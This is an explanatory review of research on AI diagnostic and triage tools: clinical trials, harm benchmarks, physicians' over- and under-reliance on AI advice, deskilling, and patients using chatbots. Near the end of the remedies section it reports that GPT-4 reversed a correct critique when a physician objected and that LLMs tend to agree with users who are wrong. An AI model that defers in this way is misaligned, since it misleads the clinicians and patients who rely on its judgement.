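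Two weeks is too short to see some of the benefit. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert she would have sent him home, and if his cold had cleared up within 14 days, the trial would probably have counted his case as a success. One case can't show how often the trial's measure misses a benefit like this.

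### Trials elsewhere

A Swiss trial found no benefit even in diagnostic quality (Hautz and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*). It tested Isabel Pro, a commercial program that produces a differential from the findings a physician enters. Four emergency departments switched in random order between using the program and working without it for adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms. Swissinfo reports that among about 1,200 patients, 18% of each group had problems with the quality of their diagnosis within two weeks.

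In the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, Hautz concludes that the AI available at the time would not solve the problem of misdiagnosis. That conclusion is broader than a trial of one program can support, particularly since newer LLMs work very differently. But these patients had the kind of complaint for which a list of possible diseases ought to help, and an 18% problem rate left plenty of room for improvement.

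Trials have had more success at saving time. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients waiting to see specialists at two hospitals in western China. A randomly chosen two thirds first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA, which took their history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The specialist read the report in about 15 seconds. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7%. This saved physicians time overall, but patients spent longer in total because of the chatbot session.

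Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the physician, but they knew they had used it, which could have influenced their answers. Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.7 out of 5 for coordinating care, against 1.7 for the usual reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. The specialists' notes showed no detectable change in diagnoses, tests or treatments. This suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot, but it also provides no evidence that they made better decisions. The trial mainly measured time and ratings, so it does not show whether the shorter consultations affected patients' health.

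A third trial had a similar result but involved no patients. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with or without Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based product certified in Europe for medical use. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 without it. They listed the correct disease first in 33.3% of answers with the software and 35.0% without. The software alone also scored 33.3%, so it could do little to improve their accuracy on these cases. The trial also found signs that physicians relied on it too much. All three diseases were uncommon, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. Although the trial was randomized and the software certified, results from written cases are not evidence about patients.

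### Grading the harm in advice

Serious harm is too rare for most trials to measure, so some researchers grade how much harm an LLM's advice could do if someone followed it exactly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the most detailed test of this kind in *First, do NOHARM*, and a 2026 revision covers newer models.

1. The team took 100 written questions that primary-care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.

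2. Eight LLMs suggested good and bad actions for each case. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249.

3. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the choice is debatable. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it so.

4. The LLM under test writes its advice. Another LLM compares the advice with the rated actions and records each harmful action that it recommends (an error of commission) and each necessary one that it leaves out (an error of omission).

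For a woman with lower abdominal pain, a pregnancy test might be rated 9. An LLM that lists ectopic pregnancy among the possible diagnoses but never recommends the test would get credit for top-5 accuracy and still commit a severe error of omission.

Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Commercial tools that look up medical references before answering did better than general-purpose LLMs. The team also scored a physician who does nothing, which led to potentially severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst LLM was safer than doing nothing, though its rate of dangerous cases was still two thirds as high.

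These figures don't mean that a quarter of patients would be harmed. The grading LLM was strict and often marked an action as missing when the advice implied it but didn't state it. Many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told. The cases were also harder than usual because they came from questions that had puzzled a primary-care physician.

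Omissions dominate in other studies too. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful advice and for harmful omissions, and omissions scored higher in all six. GPT-5.2 scored much lower than Mistral Large for harmful advice (0.09 against 0.61) but higher for omissions (1.13 against 0.86). This could happen if training a model to avoid saying anything dangerous also teaches it to leave out things the patient needs. Claude Opus graded the answers, including its own, so small differences between models mean little.

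Physicians' ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing them with ratings from a jury of LLMs, which would make it practical to check far more answers. But if the LLMs tend to leave out the same things, the jury would miss those omissions in the answers it checks.

Omissions also matter in judging the Kenyan alert review, which covered only red alerts, where the tool had flagged a problem. If AI Consult misses a dangerous condition, the officer sees a green check mark, which may be worse than seeing nothing. To find out how often that happens, the panel would have to review a large sample of visits with only green check marks.

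## Physicians who rely on the machine too much or too little

Physicians under-rely on a machine when they reject its correct advice, and over-rely on it when they accept wrong advice that their own judgement or a check would have corrected. Two results point to under-reliance. In the AMIE study, the LLM alone listed the correct diagnosis more often than physicians who could consult it, and in Nairobi, clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that a panel reviewed. The same physician can make both mistakes, and a change that reduces one can increase the other.

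### The arithmetic of a physician and a machine

Three numbers determine how often a physician with a machine reaches the right diagnosis:

accuracy of the pair = m × f + (1 − m) × r

Here m is the machine's accuracy, f is the share of its correct advice that ends in a correct decision, and r is the share of its errors that the physician corrects. Relying on the machine too little lowers f, and relying on it too much lowers r.

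Suppose the machine is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. If the physician decides correctly for 95% of those 900 (f = 95%), she is right about 855 and wrongly rejects the machine's answer for the other 45. If she also corrects the machine for 30% of the 100 patients it got wrong (r = 30%), she is right about 30 more. Her total is 885 patients, or 88.5%, which is slightly worse than the machine's 90% alone.

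A physician who uses the machine diagnoses more accurately than the machine alone only if the wrong diagnoses she corrects outnumber the right ones she rejects. This gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject.

| Machine alone (m) | Correct advice used (f) | Errors corrected (r) | Pair | r needed to match the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
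| 90% | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 90.8% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 10% | 94.2% | impossible |

The machine improves by 5 points between the first two rows, but the pair improves by little more than 2. Part of the shortfall comes from the assumed drop in r, which is plausible. Suppose a careful check of the machine's advice takes three minutes and exposes 60% of its errors. If the machine is wrong in one case in ten, a physician who checks every case finds an error about every 50 minutes of checking. If it is wrong in one case in a hundred, she finds one about every eight hours. A busy physician who finds no errors all day will start to skip checks. Checking half of the cases gives an r of 30%, and checking a sixth of them gives 10%.

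The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since a machine that improves probably gets the easy cases right first. This argument is still untested, because none of the experiments described below varied the machine's error rate to see whether r falls.

The table doesn't mean that hospitals should remove physicians from diagnosis. A physician who is right 75% of the time without help gains a great deal from any of these machines. The formula also counts all errors equally, so it would undervalue a physician who wrongly overrules the machine about a few harmless rashes but catches one ectopic pregnancy that the machine missed.

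### Good advice that goes unused

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to under-reliance on LLMs. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half also had GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored every part.

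The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The data are compatible with an effect between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

These scores measure written reasoning, so they can't be used directly in the formula. The LLM may have scored higher partly because it fills in every box of a form, which a physician with 50 minutes left and four cases to go will not do. Still, physicians who had access to the LLM gained little of its lead. The researchers suspected poor prompting, which is reasonable given that 29 of the 50 physicians used LLMs less than once a month. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review (Sánchez, 2026), points out that the trial did not test this or any other explanation, such as physicians dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

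The result was different for planning care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that began in the same weeks, 92 physicians planned care for the patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave Goh's six diagnostic cases to 70 other physicians and changed how the physicians worked with the LLM. They gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, mark the disagreements and criticize every candidate diagnosis. Some physicians saw the LLM's analysis first. Others wrote their own answers, pasted them into the LLM with the case, and could then revise them.

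Physicians averaged 85% when the LLM went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using only references. The LLM alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it. So physicians in this trial gained most of the LLM's advantage over physicians without it, while those in Goh's trial gained almost none.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the LLM's analysis, so part of their 7-point gain could come from a second look at the case. That objection doesn't apply to the physicians who saw the LLM's analysis first, and they did at least as well. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But 39% of the physicians in this trial used such tools every week, compared with 16% in Goh's, so we can't separate the effect of a better workflow from that of another year of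 practice.

Formal training may also help, but *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomized trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, can't show how much the training adds because every participant received it.

Physicians can under-rely on AI that reads medical images as well as on chatbots. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. An AI model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar's team concluded that the radiologists gave the output too little weight. The AI helped most when its confidence was high and the radiologist's was low, and it did harm when its own confidence was low.

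### Wrong advice that physicians accept

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, so some plant the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

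| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, or around 37 points for the first diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the LLM, so the loss was presumably larger still among those who did.

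The trial had no group without an LLM, so it can't show whether three good recommendations made up for three bad ones. Sánchez notes that it also had no untrained group. The course may have helped, but it clearly did not fully protect physicians from bad recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study that did compare AI advice with no advice. In it, 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong advice than with none.

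Experience partly protects physicians from the machine's errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula to the results, first for a machine that is right 70% of the time, as in those 40 cases, and then for a more accurate one.

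| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (f) | Correct when it was wrong (r) | Pair, if m = 70% | Pair, if m = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Experience more than doubled r and hardly changed f. As a result, the most experienced group did slightly better than a mediocre machine, but they would still do far worse than a good one. The ratings affected no patients and the AI was fictitious, so the percentages may not apply in a working clinic. The direction of the bias is unclear, because radiologists might be more careful with real patients but would also see fewer errors, which could make them less alert.

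Physicians treat human advice in much the same way. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI system.

A machine can also mislead physicians by failing to flag a disease. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without prompts. The study had only ten readers, and its examinations included an unusually large share of AI errors, but the finding supports the concern about AI Consult's green check marks.

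### Both mistakes in one simulated clinic

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) left the software to make its own errors instead of planting them. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a program built on GPT-4o processed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the physicians anything.

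Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations with the program's help and 62.3% without it. The gain is substantial, but the unaided physicians were not allowed to look anything up, and at least one of the study's authors works for Medsys AI, the company that makes the program.

The program also produced suggestions when nobody could see them, so the study shows what physicians would have done without seeing them. The published counts are enough to roughly calculate f and r for the physician's first diagnosis, assuming that a diagnosis matching a correct suggestion was itself correct.

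| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct when the program was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Physician correct when the program was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Physician gave the program's wrong diagnosis | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Physician correct overall | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

Seeing the program's suggestions made the physicians right more often in the cases it got right, and less than half as often in the cases it got wrong. With the suggestions, they were right in 56% of consultations, while the program alone was right in 64% of the same consultations. These are small numbers from 13 people, and the published difference in how often physicians gave the program's wrong diagnosis could be due to chance (17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 37).

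When the program was wrong and its suggestion was hidden, physicians still gave the same wrong diagnosis 40% of the time, presumably because the cases themselves were misleading. In a simpler study without this comparison, researchers would have blamed over-reliance for the full 57% found when physicians saw the suggestion.

The program seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter, where it fell by 8. Some of this pattern is probably an illusion, because the team called a case easy if the unaided physicians had solved it. Cases they solved by luck therefore counted as easy and left physicians who used the program little room to do better.

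### When a ranked list misleads

Spitzer and colleagues used their twenty cases with scans to test how an LLM should present its advice. They randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. One group worked alone, and the other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different form: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Every radiologist had to write one diagnosis per case.

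| Form of advice | LLM's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed the first diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The list did badly, which is a problem for using machines to produce differential diagnoses. Its first entry was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those seven the right answer was further down. Radiologists mostly chose the first entry anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, lets a reader find the step that doesn't fit.

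The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. GPT-4 gave better answers when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw that format also received better advice. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. The advantage was no longer significant when the team kept only the cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, but this also removed the cases where advice could make the most difference. Each format had only four to seven wrong answers, partly on different cases.

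The task also matters. These radiologists could submit only one diagnosis, whereas the physicians in the AMIE study could submit ten, and the LLM's suggestions helped them mainly by adding the right disease lower on the list. A ranked list seems useful to a physician who will test its entries, but risky for one who must choose a single diagnosis immediately.

Explanations are a weak safeguard in either case. Radiologists were about as likely to follow GPT-4's diagnosis when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its answer is hard to verify. A physician can check a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis of lupus can take almost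 as much work as making it.

### Losing the skill, or never acquiring it

Physicians who get used to a machine may do worse when it is unavailable. They may also correct fewer of its errors, because they no longer recognize them. Researchers call this deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

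In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced physicians performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the physicians found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

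The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In a comment carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The heavier workload may have left physicians tired or hurried, which would lead them to find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The total also implies that physicians used the software for 734 patients in the second period. If they tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer, and the detection rate among them would have fallen without any loss of skill.

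*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test in Norway. Thirteen physicians performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

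| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between the physicians, neither group did significantly better or worse once the software was removed than before. The software had helped the inexperienced physicians while it was on, but they apparently learned nothing lasting from it. For the experienced physicians, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), not adjusted for differences between patients. In Poland, the adjusted odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 0.69.

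The Norwegian trial is better evidence, because it was planned in advance and compared each physician with their own earlier work over a longer period. It makes a large general loss of skill look unlikely, but it doesn't quite refute the Polish result. The Polish physicians alternated between working with and without the software, whereas in Norway it was gone for months. Someone who used the software an hour ago may still half expect its box to appear. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more evidence to confirm deskilling and that there is no established solution to it.

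Spotting a polyp is also a different skill from thinking of ectopic pregnancy as a possible diagnosis. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found no direct evidence about skill other than the Polish study, so it seems no one has measured whether LLMs erode the ability to build a differential.

Trainees have less skill to lose than experienced physicians, but relying on the machine may keep them from acquiring it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, worry that trainees in emergency medicine will use LLMs as answer engines and get too little practice at listing diagnoses, putting the dangerous ones first and changing their minds. The available evidence is more encouraging, but it again comes from colonoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy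 training*, found that trainees who had learned with detection software later did better on measures of quality than those who had learned without it, though the study covered only six physicians.

There is good reason to doubt that this applies to LLMs. Detection software shows a trainee where to look, and the trainee then sees the polyp and learns what one looks like. An LLM that names the disease at the start removes the need to search for it. A physician who never learned to make that search would be vulnerable to the LLM's mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists got only a fifth of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

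### Remedies

The evidence is weak for asking physicians to commit to a list before they see the machine's, though doing so should protect their independent judgement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went first scored 3 points lower overall, which could be chance, and 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which probably wasn't. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions helped little once physicians had formed a hypothesis.

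Some of the disadvantage may have come from the software. Physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and although GPT-4 had instructions to ignore them, it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the LLM's list 48% of the time when the LLM had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Developers could keep the second opinion independent by running the LLM on the case alone and comparing the lists afterwards. Having physicians write their list first would then be worth testing again, especially for trainees, because it makes them practise on every patient.

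Both groups in that trial received the LLM's critique of every diagnosis, and both did well. But no group received the LLM's diagnoses without the critique, so we don't know whether the critique helped. Among the physicians who diagnosed first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the LLM's analysis and fell in 12, which is a good ratio but still too many declines to ignore.

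GPT-4 was also an unreliable critic. In a tenth of the cases where the physician went first, it left out the comparison it was supposed to display. It wrongly labeled one patient's temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) a fever, then immediately reversed its answer when the physician objected. Everett and colleagues note that LLMs also tend to agree with users who are wrong, so such a critic is likely to back down when a physician is confidently mistaken.

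Listing alternatives alone did not help the radiologists. Goh and colleagues suggest having the LLM point out the findings that do not fit, which is closer to how a sceptical colleague would help. None of the trials here tested that by itself. A simple trial could give two groups the same ranked list and show only one group the strongest finding against the first entry.

A physician can't check everything, so software could issue an alert only when its diagnosis differs from the physician's. Suppose a physician diagnoses 75% of 1,000 patients correctly and a machine diagnoses 90% correctly.

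| | Patients | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | no |
| Only the machine right | 200 | yes |
| Only the physician right | 50 | yes |
| Both wrong, different diagnoses | 10 | yes |
| Both wrong, same diagnosis | 40 | no |

The physician now has 260 disagreements to think about instead of 1,000 pieces of advice. If she accepts the machine's diagnosis in 180 of the 200 cases where it is right, and keeps her own in 25 of the 50 where she is right, together they diagnose 90.5% of cases correctly, slightly more than the machine alone. Better judgement could raise that to 95% at most, unless she also orders a test that shows both diagnoses are wrong.

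The drawback is that the machine would stay silent on the 40 shared errors, and its silence would look like confirmation. Shared errors make up 40% of the machine's errors in this example, the same share as in the Spanish simulation. A pregnancy test or another compulsory check for a must-not-miss condition should therefore be done whether or not the machine and the physician disagree.

Rajpurkar proposes a related rule, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. His X-ray results fit this rule, but nothing in the summary of his talk suggests that anyone has tried it on patients. It would also require the AI's confidence to match its accuracy, and physicians to recognize when they are likely to be wrong.

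Sánchez proposes auditing how well physicians diagnose unaided, but says the proposal still needs testing. Regular practice without the machine has even less evidence behind it, and practising on real patients can harm them. If a physician is right 75% of the time alone and 88.5% with a machine, diagnosing one case in ten without it adds about 14 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Old cases with known answers would give physicians the same practice without harming anyone, and they would find out the same afternoon which ones they got wrong.

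## Patients who use it without a clinician

The 28-year-old with abdominal pain could have typed her symptoms into a chatbot before deciding whether to go to hospital. The chatbot would have had less information than her physician, because no one could have pressed on the sore spot and felt her muscles tighten. She might not have mentioned the date of her last period, having no reason to connect it with what felt like a stomach upset. If the chatbot had then advised her to wait until Monday, no one would have checked that advice before she followed it. Physicians correct some wrong suggestions, though they accept others.

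A physician tries to name the condition, while a person at home mainly has to decide how urgently to seek care and from whom, which clinicians call triage. Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy both require going to hospital the same day, so a patient can choose correctly without knowing which one she has. Even a correct diagnosis may not settle that decision. Parsons, in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, imagines a father who learns from a chatbot that his feverish toddler likely has an ear infection. The diagnosis is probably right, but the father still doesn't know which change in the child should send them to a doctor.

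### Symptom checkers

Before chatbots, people could use symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that take a list of symptoms and return possible diagnoses and triage advice. Semigran and colleagues published the first systematic test of them in 2015. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, they took 45 written cases from textbooks and similar sources. A third were emergencies, a third needed an ordinary appointment, and a third needed no professional care. A researcher entered each case into the programs.

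The 23 programs put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations. Physicians who worked through nearly the same cases did so in 72%, according to the review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. The programs gave the right triage advice 57% of the time, and when they were wrong, they usually recommended too much care. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* notes that they recognized only a third of the cases that needed no care.

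*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* repeated the test in 2020 with 22 programs and the same cases. Median triage accuracy had hardly changed (59.1% in 2015, 55.8% in 2020), but the balance of errors had shifted. In 2015, the programs overstated the urgency of a case 2.8 times for every time they understated it. By 2020 the ratio was 1.1 to 1, and the programs missed more than 40% of emergencies. Making all of a program's advice less urgent cuts needless visits, but it also sends fewer people with emergencies to hospital.

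People without medical training do about as well as symptom checkers on these cases. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults chose the right level of care in 60.9% of cases, compared with 58% for 15 symptom checkers. The programs were better at spotting emergencies and caught 80.6% of them.

Chatbots now reach far more people than symptom checkers did. Users of one public checker, Symptomate, completed 116,890 sessions in 28 weeks of 2025, or about 600 a day (*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*). OpenAI reported about 40 million people a day in early 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. Accounts differ on whether that figure covers everyone who asks ChatGPT about health or only users of ChatGPT Health, a feature launched that January. The first seems likelier, since the feature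 was only weeks old. An older survey found that one in six American adults asked a chatbot about health at least once a month.

### What 1,298 people did with a chatbot

In the tests of symptom checkers, a researcher typed in the findings instead of a patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included ordinary people in their experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

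1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance.

2. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Their combined lists became the reference.

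3. Each participant read up to two scenarios and imagined being the patient. Three randomly chosen groups talked to an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

4. Participants chose a level of care and named every condition they considered relevant. Naming one condition from the reference list was enough to count as correct.

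The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| LLM alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
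| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with an LLM, which implies a rate of roughly 45% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

On average, the conversations lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy before the LLM had mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more between its suggestions and the participant's answer. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 participants began with only part of the necessary information, and nine of those 16 never added to it. The LLMs also made mistakes. One recommended the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain, and another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with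 the case.

The larger loss came when participants had to choose among the suggestions. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they chose little better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. Unlike physicians, they had no way to test the suggestions. One participant explained their choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

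News Decoder's *Does AI know more than your doctor?* describes two conversations from the study in which participants given the brain-bleed scenario reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in bright light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot recommended emergency care. It advised the other to rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important finding, so it makes some sense that the answers differed. But a physician would have asked how the headache began, and a severe headache with a stiff neck can be meningitis even if it came on slowly.

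The experiment's participants weren't ill, were paid £2.25 each, and described symptoms they had only read about. A frightened patient might try harder or think less clearly. Part of the gap in naming conditions may also exist because an LLM can easily list more candidates than a person bothers to write down. Neither limitation explains why the people with a search engine did better.

Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios. This weakens studies that use an LLM as the patient, including several that rank newer models.

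### Whether newer models would do better

All three LLMs date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would score higher on medical tests, but doubt that the people using them would do better as a result. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a commentary that draws on their results, argues that the models lack something other than knowledge. That fits the results for naming conditions, which the LLMs did almost perfectly on their own. It fits the triage results less well, because the LLMs chose the right level of care only 56% of the time even when given the whole scenario.

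Current products are more capable. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind free ChatGPT, performs about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). But such tests grade the chatbot's answer, not what a person does after reading it.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial in which 600 people without medical training read a case written by a real patient and decided whether it called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. They then saw a results screen from either ChatGPT or Ada, one of the best symptom checkers, and chose again. Correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's advice, but went from 54.8% to 54.2% among those who saw ChatGPT's.

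Nobody in the trial had to describe a symptom, so missing information can't explain ChatGPT's failure to help. ChatGPT's advice may have been less accurate than Ada's, or harder to turn into a decision. In interviews for the same study, some people said too much information overwhelmed them. Researchers had entered the symptoms into Ada, an advantage it would not have at home.

Newer chatbots may be more useful for helping patients prepare for a medical visit, where an error does less damage than it would in deciding whether to make one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. One group used an ordinary chatbot, and two used versions that followed a set structure to prepare them for an appointment. People with the structured versions more often felt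 prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated those conversations as more complete and about equally safe. The survey came straight after the chat, so it did not measure how the appointment went.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of a consumer product, and appeared seven weeks after ChatGPT Health was launched. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and other measurements. They made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had downplayed the symptoms. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians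 had set the correct answers.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, although newspapers and websites reported that it missed half of all emergencies. The researchers tested four textbook emergencies separately.

| Emergency | Responses | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
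| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

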